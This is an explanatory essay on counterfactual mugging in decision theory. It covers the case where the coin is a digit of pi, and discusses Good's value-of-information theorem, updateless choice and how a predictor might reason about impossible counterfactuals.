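# Should You Use a Computed Answer in Counterfactual Mugging?

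## What is counterfactual mugging, and what changes when the coin is a calculation?

Counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but not everything about its situation. Vladimir Nesov posted it on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in March 2009. The problem is whether you should pay for a benefit you would have received only if things had gone differently.

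In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a visit from a predictor, which he and most later writers call Omega. The predictor never lies, and it can work out what you would do in situations you never face. It tells you that it tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. The problem is whether to pay.

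Nesov ruled out several easy reasons to pay. Paying has no other effects, and you will never meet the predictor again, so you have no reputation to build. You first hear of the game after the toss, so you could not have committed to paying beforehand (say, by signing a contract that fines you $1,000 for refusing). He also asked readers to treat the coin as deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a truly random coin lands heads in some other branch, and you might take comfort in a copy of yourself collecting the prize there. With a deterministic coin, almost no branch contains that copy, and paying simply leaves you $100 poorer.

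From before the toss the deal looks excellent. Call the chance of tails q. A policy of paying, where a policy is a rule that fixes what you do for each thing you might observe, is then worth

(1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. For a fair coin q is one half, and paying comes out at (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950. The coin could be badly loaded against you and the policy would still be a good one: it breaks even only when q reaches 100/101, or about 99%. Nor does the predictor have to be perfect. With these stakes and a fair coin, it is enough that your being a payer raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

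After the toss you know that the coin fell tails. Put q = 1 into the same formula and paying is worth −$100.

### Updating and updateless choice

People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about whether to pay, because they disagree about which q to use. An agent that *updates* picks the act that looks best given everything it now knows. It has learned that the coin fell tails, so it uses q = 1 and keeps its money. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that looked best from an earlier state of knowledge and follows it whatever it learns later. It still uses q = ½, so it pays.

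The idea of updateless choice took shape on the same forum a few months later, when Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed an algorithm that never explicitly revises its probabilities based on what it observes. Counterfactual mugging was his first worked example. People often describe the proposal as choosing policies instead of acts, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) uses the term *policy selection*. This description omits the essential step, which is to leave the observation out of the expected-value calculation. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, selecting a whole policy doesn't help if you still condition on what you have seen. Someone who compares "always pay after tails" with "never pay after tails" while already certain of tails will choose never to pay.

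Refusing is appealing because the coin has landed, so you won't get the $10,000 whether or not you pay the $100. One commenter under Nesov's post objected that the equal chance of winning and losing was not part of the situation, since the predictor had already tossed the coin and you had lost. The two best-known decision theories also imply that you should refuse, according to LessWrong's reference page on the problem. Causal decision theory counts only what your act causes, and evidential decision theory counts whatever your act is evidence for.

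The case for paying starts from what you would have wanted beforehand. Suppose the coin had come up heads and the predictor had told you that it would have given you $10,000 if you were the kind of person who pays after tails. You would have wished to be that kind of person. Another commenter argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y should do X when Y happens. The forum's article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the problem with causal and evidential decision theory as *dynamic inconsistency*, because an agent following either theory would agree to pay if asked early enough but would refuse when the time came. Hardly anyone disputes that you should commit to paying if you get the chance in advance, but people disagree about whether you should pay if you never had that chance.

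A more everyday version came up in the comments. Two tickets are left in a $10,000 draw, at $100 each, and one of them must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Do you owe Bob $100? The first people to answer thought you did, one of them because the ticket had been worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. The parallel is loose, as others soon objected. You have a friendship with Bob to look after, and nothing in the story makes whether he gives you a winning ticket depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing one. Without those differences, the intuition that you should pay is weaker, though many readers still have it.

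A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the structure of counterfactual mugging, but replaces the strange benefactor with an opponent who is good at reading people. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it. Her opponent can predict how she plays but cannot see a hidden card. He then estimates the chance that her card is high, and the higher his estimate, the more money she loses. If she draws a low card, she would do best to show it. But if she always shows low cards, he will know that any hidden card is high. Averaged over both draws, she does better to keep every card hidden. This means accepting a small loss when she draws low to reduce what she would have lost had she drawn high.

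*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes a stronger claim for the updateless side, that wherever the two approaches differ, agents using policy selection outperform agents that condition on what they observe. In counterfactual mugging, this is true if you score the agents by their expected winnings before the toss. Anyone inclined to refuse to pay will ask why agents should still be scored that way after the toss.

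### The coin becomes a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009) replaces the coin toss with a calculation. The predictor announces that it has computed the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so the predictor asks you for $100. Had the digit been odd, the predictor would have given you $10,000, provided that you would pay if it were even. Later writers call a mathematical fact used this way a *logical coin*, and the parity of the millionth digit of pi became a standard choice.

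Nesov challenged the contrast between a coin, which could land either way, and a mathematical truth, which could not be otherwise. The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Given the flick of the thumb and the air currents, a deterministic coin could have landed only one way, and we say it had an even chance only because we didn't know those things. Similarly, someone who has never looked up the 10,000th digit of pi can treat "odd" and "even" as two open possibilities.

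The two cases still differ in practice because you can calculate a digit of pi without any new evidence, whereas to learn how a coin fell you have to look at it or take the predictor's word. An ordinary computer produces ten thousand digits in well under a second. So while you are deciding whether to pay, you could calculate the digit and learn for certain whether you could ever have received the $10,000.

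### How a settled fact can have a probability of one half

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what you already accept but that you have not calculated. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces it by asking for the digit of pi in position 10^100. Most people will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, although the digit is not random and mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi. Five of the ten values are even, so the same reasoning gives "the digit is even" a probability of about one half.

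Textbook probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. It gives logically equivalent statements the same probability. Every provable statement is equivalent to something trivially true, so it gets probability 1. An agent that obeyed the theory would be logically omniscient, and would already know every digit of pi. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that a person required to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this complaint.

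The same worry came up on LessWrong in 2012, when a commenter remarked that no consistent set of probabilities could make the axioms of arithmetic certain and still give 50% to a claim about the millionth digit of pi. Someone replied that the assignment is consistent with what you know now, and becomes inconsistent only for a being that has already worked everything out. That describes fairly well how people reason in practice, but it doesn't tell us which of the many possible assignments are sensible. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that merely relaxing the textbook rules of probability until somebody finds a proof leaves the same gap.

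*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) proposes a betting standard for judging the probabilities an agent gives to the results of calculations. It treats those probabilities as prices at which anyone may trade. The agent is reasonable if no trading strategy that runs in a feasible amount of time can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited sum. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, an agent that meets this standard comes to give about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" once n is large, since otherwise a trader could keep profiting by betting against it on digit after digit. The guarantee applies only in the long run, not to the 10,000th digit in particular.

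An agent's *logical prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to mathematical statements before calculating them. Everyone has one, at least roughly. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) makes the contentious suggestion that an agent might have to keep acting on its logical prior after doing the calculation, just as the updateless agent keeps acting on q = ½ after seeing tails. Dai's 2009 proposal did not settle the matter. He called logical uncertainty an open problem and used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder for the solution.

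A probability of one half also leaves part of the problem unspecified. In ordinary logic a falsehood implies everything, so if the digit is even, "the digit is odd" implies that you win a billion dollars. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* uses this to show how a careless bettor could conclude that he should pay an absurd price for an even-money wager. The predictor has a related difficulty, since it has to work out what you would do in a case that contradicts arithmetic.

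### Three situations that look alike

Discussions of the logical version go wrong most easily over what the agent is able to calculate, and when.

Sometimes the agent cannot calculate the digit, for example because the agent is a person with no computer and the digit is far too hard to calculate by hand. This person's only evidence is the predictor's statement that the digit is even, which plays the same role as the report of tails in the original problem, so your answer should be the same in both cases. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that an agent in this position should pay.

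Another agent could calculate the digit but has not yet done so. It has a method for producing the answer, but it still doesn't know the digit, since, as Nesov remarked in the comments to his second post, having a program's source code is not the same as knowing how it behaves. However, it could quickly work out the digit, and could have done so earlier. That makes it harder to appeal to what the agent would have agreed to in advance, because if someone had offered it the deal yesterday, it could have worked out the digit then and turned the deal down. In the extreme case in the workshop notes, the agent finds the answer as obvious as 1 = 1, and the verdict is that it should refuse.

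The hardest case is an agent that could not calculate the digit when its policy was fixed but can now. It goes back to Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), in which you are a machine that cares only about making paperclips. The predictor has given you control of a universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. You check, and the digit is odd. A rival that cares only about staples then asks you to hand over the universe, arguing that before either of you knew the digit, you would both have wanted to commit to a swap.

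*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* applies the situation to counterfactual mugging. An AI too weak to calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor program, which will have enough computing power and will meet the predictor. The AI receives the winnings and losses. It decides only whether the successor should pay if asked, which is equivalent to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI values this bet at $4,950, so it writes a program that pays. Later the successor calculates that the digit is even and is asked for $100, which now looks like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

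If the predictor had offered the successor an ordinary bet on the digit, almost everyone would agree that it should calculate the digit first and bet on the answer. The calculation is just as easy and its result just as certain in counterfactual mugging, but should the result change what the agent does?

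## Why is the same calculation worth using in an ordinary bet?

One reader of *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* couldn't see why a weak agent would write a successor that pays instead of one that calculates the millionth digit of pi and makes the winning choice. To check their understanding, the reader restated the problem. Someone offers you a bet that wins a lot of money if the digit comes out one way and loses a little if it comes out the other, and you have the chance to build a calculator. The reader found it absurd that you should apparently take the bet even after calculating that you will lose it.

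Someone replied that this was "just a bet", not counterfactual mugging, and that in a bet you should use the calculator. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor works out what you would have done had the digit been different, and your prize depends on that. The commenter thought the right decision in that case was probably not to use the calculator, but admitted to being something of an outlier and expected other people's intuitions to differ. The post likewise describes the goal as an agent that pays in the mugging but calculates the digit when someone offers it a straight bet.

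Any argument for paying in counterfactual mugging therefore must not imply that you should ignore an available calculator in an ordinary bet. If it did, that would be a good reason to reject it.

### What the calculation is worth

The payoff of an *ordinary bet* depends only on the fact and on what you actually do, not on what you would have done if the fact had been different. Suppose a bet has the same stakes as the mugging, so you win $10,000 if the digit is odd and lose $100 if it is even. Before calculating, you give each possibility a probability of one half.

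| What you do | Digit odd | Digit even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without calculating | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Decline without calculating | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, then accept only if odd | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

Before costs, the calculation is worth $50 to you, the difference between $5,000 and $4,950, because it removes a one-in-two chance of losing $100. If it costs less than $50 in time and electricity, it is worth doing.

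The figure is small because the odds are so generous that you would accept the bet without calculating. If you could lose $10,000 as well as win it, accepting without calculating would be worth nothing on average, and the calculation would be worth $5,000. The value also depends on how unsure you are. With the original stakes, it peaks at about $99, when you think the chance of an odd digit is 1/101 and are indifferent between accepting and declining. It falls to zero as you become certain either way.

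### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. If you can get evidence for free before you choose, you never expect to do worse by getting it, and you expect to do better if it might change your choice. Others had reached the idea earlier. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), reports one version in two unpublished manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s and another in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected 1931 paper.

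The proof is short. Suppose the evidence can come out in several ways, E₁, E₂ and so on. Write P(Eₖ) for the probability of a result, and V(A | Eₖ) for the expected value of an act A once you have learned that result. If you choose now, you have to pick one act to cover every result, so the best you can do is

max over A of Σₖ P(Eₖ) × V(A | Eₖ).

If you learn the result first, you can pick again each time, which gives you

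Σₖ P(Eₖ) × (max over A of V(A | Eₖ)).

These expressions contain the same quantities and differ only in when you take the maximum. Learning first can't give a lower value, because you could still choose the act you would choose now after every result, and you would switch only to a better one. The two values are equal only if one act is best after every result that might occur. In the wager, accepting is best after "odd" and declining is best after "even", so learning first gives a higher value.

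Good assumed that you learn the result for certain. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves proved the same thing for uncertain evidence, such as the output of a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose yours gets the parity right 90% of the time. After it displays an even digit, there is a 10% chance that the true digit is odd, so accepting the bet is still worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910. You should accept whatever the display shows, so this calculator neither helps nor harms you. It would help only if its accuracy exceeded 100/101, or about 99%. At 99.9%, it would be worth about $45. The seemingly absurd advice to take the bet even when the calculator shows a losing digit is therefore correct if the calculator is inaccurate enough.

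### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms spells out several assumptions, including that you give up nothing to get the evidence, or at least less than you expect to gain from it. You also have to expect that you will revise your probabilities correctly and then choose the act that looks best. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has no reason to want an experiment, because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

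Looking also must not spoil the thing you are choosing about. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Abbott keeps asking whether it is dry, and Costello keeps saying yes. When the moment comes, Costello explains that he is sure because he lit the match a little while ago, so his test has used it up.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the conclusion is plainly false unless you add more conditions. In one of his examples, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you prefer the novel for its suspense. Someone offers to tell you who the villain is before you choose. Knowing would make the novel worse, and you would then prefer the biography, so it is sensible to turn down the free information.

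None of this is a problem when you bet on a digit of pi, because calculating the digit changes neither the digit nor the stakes.

### Learning by calculating

Good's theorem is about evidence, and a calculation brings in no outside evidence. The logically omniscient agent of textbook probability theory would learn nothing from one. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) addresses this by counting a possibility as open for a person until that person's own experience or reasoning has ruled it out. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops the idea in detail. If the millionth digit is even, it is mathematically impossible for it to be odd, but that possibility stays open for you until you do the calculation. Calculating rules it out, just as seeing that a coin landed tails rules out heads.

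Good's proof then works as before, with the sums taken over the possibilities open to you. Pettigrew uses this result to explain what is wrong with never bothering to work anything out, even though it can be rational not to know the consequences of what you accept. Hacking had already seen that, by Good's theorem, you should do the reasoning whenever you expect the gain to outweigh the effort and expense. A student who has just met truth tables may reasonably be unsure of a logical law that a lecturer who has derived it a hundred times has no excuse for doubting. In the wager, you should spend at most $50 on the calculation. An ordinary computer finds the 10,000th digit for far less than that, so you should calculate it. Nobody can calculate the digit in position 10^100, so if the bet is on that digit, you should accept without knowing it.

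Skyrms assumes even less structure than Pettigrew. You might think about a subject for a while without a list of possible results (Good called probabilities that change in this way "dynamic"). The theorem still holds as long as you regard the coming change of mind as learning, meaning that if you found out now that you would end up giving a claim probability x, you would already give it probability x. Your present probability is then the average of the ones you might end up with. Someone about to calculate a digit satisfies this condition, because they are at one half now and expect to end up at 1 or at 0 with equal chances. Ulysses doesn't satisfy it before he hears the sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe but doesn't take that as a reason to think so now.

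Pettigrew concludes that a reasoner for whom thinking takes no time or effort should know all of logic, but the 2013 workshop notes suggest that an agent following the right decision theory would refuse to calculate certain things. If effortless calculation can never hurt, it is hard to see why anyone would want such a theory. Either the notes are wrong or one of the assumptions behind Good's theorem fails in counterfactual mugging.

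### The assumption that fails in the mugging

The proof's assumptions that the calculation takes little effort and is accurate hold equally well in the mugging and the bet. The proof fails in the mugging because it picks the best act separately for each result. You can do this only if what you do after one result doesn't change the payoffs after the others. That condition holds in the bet, where declining when the digit is even has no effect on the $10,000 you collect when it is odd.

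In the mugging, by contrast, a policy of refusing to pay saves you $100 if the digit is even but loses you the $10,000 prize if it is odd.

You might try to make Good's theorem apply by treating a whole policy as a single act. The policies of paying and refusing then have the same payoffs as accepting and declining the bet without knowing the digit. By Good's reasoning, you should find out the digit before choosing a policy, then choose to pay if it is odd and refuse if it is even. This would give you an average of $5,000.

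This doesn't work, because anyone who chooses a policy that way would have refused if the digit had been even, and the predictor pays only people who would not have refused. If its prediction takes your calculation into account, your expected winnings fall from $4,950 to zero. The $5,000 row of the table, where you calculate and then accept only if the digit is odd, has no equivalent in the mugging.

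Costello's match illustrates the assumption that fails here. Skyrms describes it as a requirement that the acts available to you after the experiment have the same effects as those available before it. Someone who becomes a payer when they learn that the digit is odd has not done the same thing as someone who was a payer all along, even if both would now sincerely say "I pay".

The weak agent would write a successor that calculates the digit and takes only the winning side if the predictor offered that deal. But the predictor offers it only a choice between a successor that pays when asked and one that doesn't, and the weak agent expects to do better with the one that pays.

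### When it costs you to be informed

Information can also hurt you in everyday dealings, once other people adjust to your having it. Suppose you are selling a used car that is equally likely to be sound or worthless. If it is sound, it is worth $10,000 to you and $14,000 to a buyer who needs it more. If neither of you knows its condition, it is worth an average of $5,000 to you and $7,000 to the buyer, so a sale at $6,000 leaves you both better off on average.

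Now suppose you have the engine inspected but can't prove what the mechanic found. If the buyer doesn't know about the inspection, you sell the car for $6,000 if it is worthless and keep it if it is sound, which averages $8,000. But if the buyer knows, the sale falls through. You would accept less than $10,000 only if the car were worthless, and the buyer won't pay $10,000 or more for a car that might be worthless. You are left with a car worth $5,000 on average, $1,000 less than you would have had without the inspection.

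The buyer leaves because of how you would use the report. If you had signed a contract to sell at $6,000 whatever the mechanic found, the inspection would do no harm. Similarly, the predictor in counterfactual mugging rewards payers whether or not they have calculated the digit. But you can sign a contract before the inspection, whereas nobody gives you that chance in counterfactual mugging.

Skyrms discusses a case based on Newcomb's problem. You may take an opaque box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected you to take it alone. She then offers you a free look inside, and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An agent who follows evidential decision theory will decline, because it knows that it would take both whatever it saw, and that taking both would be a sign that the opaque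 box is empty.

Skyrms considers this a weakness of evidential decision theory and argues that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory. Schwarz disagrees, and gives an example in which a causal decision theorist also does better not to look. You have to choose a black box or a white one, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which by your current probabilities is worth only 50 cents on average. Whatever the weather, you lose by looking because the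 act of looking changes what you believe about the prediction.

The mugging is more awkward than either of these, because the information is relevant and correct, yet acting on it leaves you worse off. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, made this point in a later LessWrong discussion. Another participant had suggested that an agent with the right information and enough time to think should be able to solve problems like this one. Demski doubted this when the coin is a mathematical fact. He wrote that time to think can hurt in those cases, at least "if you fully update on that thinking".

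The loss is what you expect before you calculate, and Good's theorem measures its gains from the same point. Someone who already knows that the digit is even, and considers only what happens from then on, saves $100 by refusing. The loss comes only from acting on the answer. An agent that would pay even after finding that the digit is even has the same expected gain before calculating, $4,950, as one that never calculates.

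## What does the predictor work out, and what would the calculator have shown?

Paying is worth $4,950 beforehand only because the predictor may reward you when the digit is odd. To decide whether to do so, it has to work out whether you would have paid if the digit had been even. If it used an ordinary coin instead, anyone could test how you behave after seeing tails by showing you tails, but a digit of pi that is odd could not have been even.

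A forum commenter objected in 2012 that this leaves the problem undefined. Suppose you always check the digit before you answer. If it is odd, the predictor needs to know what you would have done if it had been even and you had verified that. But nobody can correctly verify that an odd digit is even, so there may be no correct prediction to make. The commenter suggested that if you don't check, the predictor can falsely tell you that the digit is even and see whether you pay. If you do check, it could ask what you would do if your checking procedure malfunctioned and reported an even digit, but the commenter thought this brought in doubts about your own mental faculties.

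Another participant agreed that the predictor now has to reason about an impossible case, just as the agent does, and said that stating the problem now seemed about as hard as solving it. Dai thought his own version, with the paperclip and staple machines, avoided this difficulty. He thought that solving it might require working out how the rival would have judged you in the impossible world where it had control, but that the problem could be stated without settling this.

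### Replacing the answer inside the program

Nesov had proposed a method for the predictor in 2009, in reply to someone who thought you could use the calculation and win either way. Their plan was to calculate the digit, then refuse if it is even and pay if it is odd. If it is even, you refuse and keep your $100. If it is odd, the predictor simulates you to see whether you would pay, the simulated you calculates that the digit is odd and pays, and you get the $10,000.

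Nesov expanded his reply into *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, where he argued that a simulation like this doesn't show what the predictor needs to know. His example uses the 10,001st digit of pi, which is 5, and an agent whose program amounts to "if the digit is odd, give $100". The program pays when run unchanged, because the digit is odd. But the prize depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov's predictor therefore replaces the program's test for whether the digit is odd with "false". The program now amounts to "if false, give $100", which never pays, so the agent doesn't get the prize.

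Nesov thinks we already do this when we ask what someone would have done if a coin had landed the other way. We replace their knowledge of the coin and leave everything else alone. The coin is easier because a program can store its state as a single item. The parity of a digit is the result of a calculation, which might be written so obscurely that no one could find it by reading the code. Nesov's answer was that the question determines which part to replace. If you ask what an agent would do if the nth digit were even, you are asking about whatever in the agent works out that digit.

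One commenter asked what the predictor would do with a program that pays if it can prove a contradiction. If the surgery made arithmetic inconsistent, that program would always pay. Nesov replied that the surgery introduces no contradiction, because it replaces the procedure for finding the 10,000th digit with a 7 rather than making that procedure return 7. The result is an ordinary program that differs from the original.

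### Does the surgery have a right answer?

In the comments, Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if the predictor used the 10,000th positive integer instead of the 10,000th digit of pi, or simply used 0, and if so, how anyone would compute a case in which 0 is odd. He later concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. The predictor's result would be more or less arbitrary and would depend on how its program was written.

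If you knew that program and the prize was large enough, you would rewrite yourself into whatever form made the surgery give the answer you wanted. Dai took this as a serious problem for the search for a correct decision theory. A common requirement is that an agent be *reflectively consistent*, meaning it would not want to replace its way of deciding with another. If problems like this count, no way of deciding meets the requirement, because a predictor with a different method of surgery could always give the agent a reason to change.

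Dai contrasted this with asking what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even. That question has an objective answer whether or not the statement is true, because the predictor only has to run your program with the statement as its input.

The same device helps with other problems about prediction. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are stranded in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you get there. If he is never wrong, someone who would not pay never reaches town, so it is unclear what it means to ask what that person would do there. But we can still ask how they would respond to an input that represents being in town. The wording of a related problem, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, on LessWrong's reference page includes such an input. In that problem, the predictor asks for money whichever way the coin lands, and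 the prize depends on whether you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way "and you were told" so.

Nesov accepted that some facts are harder to replace than others. Everything the agent knows about the 10,000th digit comes from one procedure, so you can change the procedure's output and trace the effects. Far more of what the agent knows depends on whether 1 is even, so replacing that fact would be difficult and the results hard to guess. He still expected the method to extend to such cases.

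Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies the way schools teach would add 30 and 8 and get 38. A machine that multiplies in binary never uses the fact that 3 × 3 is 9, so it would still get 39. Nesov replied by asking which 3 × 3 the commenter meant. You have to locate the fact in a particular system before you can ask what follows from changing it. This gives the question an answer, but the drawback is that the answer depends on the method used. The school and binary methods agree on every real multiplication, but they give different results when 3 × 3 is changed to 8. Similarly, two agents who would behave identically in every situation they could actually face might get different prizes because of how they work inside.

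It is also unclear how much else should change along with the fact. A later forum question supposes that Fermat's last theorem is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy equations such as a³ + b³ = c³. Presumably 2 + 2 is still 4, but does a particular false equation, such as 14³ + 26³ = 29³, now hold, or is it only certain that some counterexample exists? Similarly, replacing "odd" with "even" doesn't determine the digit, which could be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. An agent that uses the digit itself in its next step might act differently in each case.

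### Doubting your own program

Dai also suggested that Nesov's version might be about uncertainty over your own source code. Dai's earlier proposal for updateless choice had assumed that an agent knows its code for certain. But if the predictor makes an altered copy of you and runs it, the copy can't tell that it is a copy. So when your calculation gives an answer, either the answer is right or someone has changed your code to produce it. Since you don't know which, Dai thought you should act as if you didn't know the digit. He liked this idea because it lets you pay while still believing that a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise.

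With Nesov's stakes, you calculate that the digit is even and the predictor asks you for $100. If the digit really is even, you are the original and paying costs you $100. If it is odd, you are the altered copy and your paying wins $10,000 for the original. If you give each case a probability of one half, paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that updates on everything it learns would therefore pay too, provided it cares about the original's winnings. One commenter who reasoned this way stressed that such an agent pays to win real money, as well as money in a case that didn't happen.

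This commenter also wondered whether you could build a detector that reveals surgery even when the predictor is trying to hide it. You could then pay if you were the copy and refuse if you were the original, so you would win whatever the digit turned out to be. Calculating the digit can't serve as the detector, because the surgery replaces that calculation.

The argument depends on the predictor running something that could be you. A predictor might instead study your program and prove what an altered version would do without running it. There would then be no copy that you might be, and an updating agent would again have no reason to pay. Nesov later preferred to drop Dai's distinction. He regarded knowledge of mathematics as a kind of program that you can run, and thus as part of your source code. On this view, you are uncertain about what your code will do.

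### Choosing the shorter proof

A participant in the 2012 discussion proposed that the predictor should believe whichever conclusion about the agent has the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, ordinary logic lets you prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because a false assumption implies anything, but one proof may be much shorter than the other. This rule doesn't require the predictor to find anything inside the agent. Forum writers already used it for agents that compare their own possible actions, only one of which they will take.

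Suppose the digit is the millionth and the agent's program pays whenever the predictor asks. You can prove from the program, in a few lines, that the agent pays if the digit is even. To prove that it refuses if the digit is even, you have to calculate a million digits to show that the digit is odd, and then use the contradiction. The predictor therefore concludes that the agent would pay.

A version from 2013 adds the false statement to the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the resulting system has a short proof that the agent takes some action, much shorter than any proof that the added statement is false, then the agent would have taken that action. The rule can't give two different answers, because short proofs of two incompatible actions would combine into a short proof that the added statement is false, and the rule applies only when there is no such short proof. The person who described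 this version called it approximate and said it "falls apart in edge cases".

The rule treats calculators differently from a false report. If you assume the digit is even, a short argument shows that any accurate calculator would display an even digit, so the predictor doesn't have to alter the calculator separately.

One reader asked why the agent should lose the prize if the digit's parity has a very short proof and the agent cannot arrange for a shorter proof that it pays. The reply was that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple statements about the agent. No agent would have committed to paying on a coin as obvious as 1 = 1.

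The rule is harder to apply to people. Someone pointed out in 2013 that many mathematical problems people can't do still have solutions shorter than a reliable prediction of whether a given person will pay. Nesov's digit is easy to compute, but no one knows how to prove anything about what a human brain will decide. The rule works for short programs facing long calculations, but it doesn't help the predictor if the visitor is you and the coin is the 10,000th digit of pi.

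### Two rules for the predictor

When the digit is odd, the predictor might make either of two predictions. In *false-report prediction*, it predicts what you would do if it told you that the digit was even while every calculation still showed that it was odd. In *altered-fact prediction*, it predicts what you would do if the digit were even and every calculation agreed. When the digit really is even, the predictor tells you the truth and asks for $100, so it doesn't matter which kind of prediction it makes.

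If you don't calculate the digit, the rules are equivalent, because you have only the predictor's statement to go on. They differ if your decision depends on a calculator. A commenter on the 2013 workshop notes proposed paying only if the calculator contradicts the predictor. The predictor never lies to you, so you never actually pay. The contradiction arises only in the case that the predictor imagines, where your willingness to pay wins you the prize. But you need to trust the calculator more than you trust the predictor.

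The table compares this policy with always paying and never paying. The author calculated the figures using Nesov's stakes and a probability of one half each for "odd" and "even".

| Policy | Digit even | Digit odd, false report | Digit odd, altered fact | Average, false report | Average, altered fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
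| Refuse if the calculator confirms, pay if it contradicts | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

If you always pay, you lose $100 when the digit is even. When it is odd, the predictor finds under either rule that you would have paid, and gives you $10,000. The average is $4,950, as before. If you never pay, you neither lose nor win anything.

The remaining policy also costs nothing when the digit is even, because the calculator's display matches what the predictor told you, so you refuse to pay. Suppose the digit is odd. Under false-report prediction, the predictor imagines telling you the digit is even while your calculator displays an odd digit. You would pay, so you get $10,000, and the average is $10,000/2 = $5,000. Under altered-fact prediction, the predictor imagines a calculator that displays an even digit. This matches the predictor's statement, so you would refuse and you get nothing.

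You might instead pay if the calculator confirms the statement and refuse if the calculator contradicts it, because you don't want to give money to someone you have caught lying. Under altered-fact prediction, this policy is as good as always paying. Under false-report prediction, you pay $100 when the digit is even and miss the prize when it is odd, for an average of −$50, which is the worst result of any policy.

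The false-report averages match those for accepting, declining and calculating first in the ordinary bet on the digit. Good's theorem applies again, so the calculation is worth $50. Under false-report prediction, your response to an even or odd display matters only if the display is correct, so you can choose the better act for each display separately. Under altered-fact prediction, your response to an even display matters whether the digit is even or odd, because paying costs you $100 if it is even and wins you $10,000 if it is odd.

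So some people who seem to disagree about counterfactual mugging are answering different questions. The commenter who wanted to pay only when the calculator disagreed then suggested that the calculator should perhaps give the wrong answer too in the imagined case. The calculator would then provide no further evidence, and you should pay unconditionally. Someone replied that the workshop notes assumed this, and couldn't tell whether the two of them disagreed.

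Nesov's wording of the problem doesn't specify a rule. His surgery is closer to altered-fact prediction, since it replaces the result of your own calculation. But he describes only changes to your program, so it isn't obvious what the predictor should assume about a calculator on your desk.

If you don't know which rule the predictor uses, the stakes strongly favour always paying, at least when you judge the policies before the calculation. If r is the probability that the predictor uses altered-fact prediction, always paying is worth $4,950 whatever r is, and paying only when the calculator disagrees is worth (1 − r) × $5,000. The second policy is better only if you are more than 99% sure that the predictor uses false-report prediction.

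### A game with no impossible case

Demski suggested changing the example to avoid the objection. He used the card game from *Embedded Agency*, which LessWrong credits to his co-author Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant prefers it because counterfactual mugging feels like an attempt to trick you, whereas in the card game you create the situation yourself to keep a secret.

Alice's card is equally likely to be high or low. Once she has shown or hidden it, her opponent Bob states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. These penalties make it best for Bob to be honest. If he really thinks that the chance of a high card is h, his expected loss is

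h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p²,

which is smallest when p = h. They play only once, and Bob is in another room where he can't see her face.

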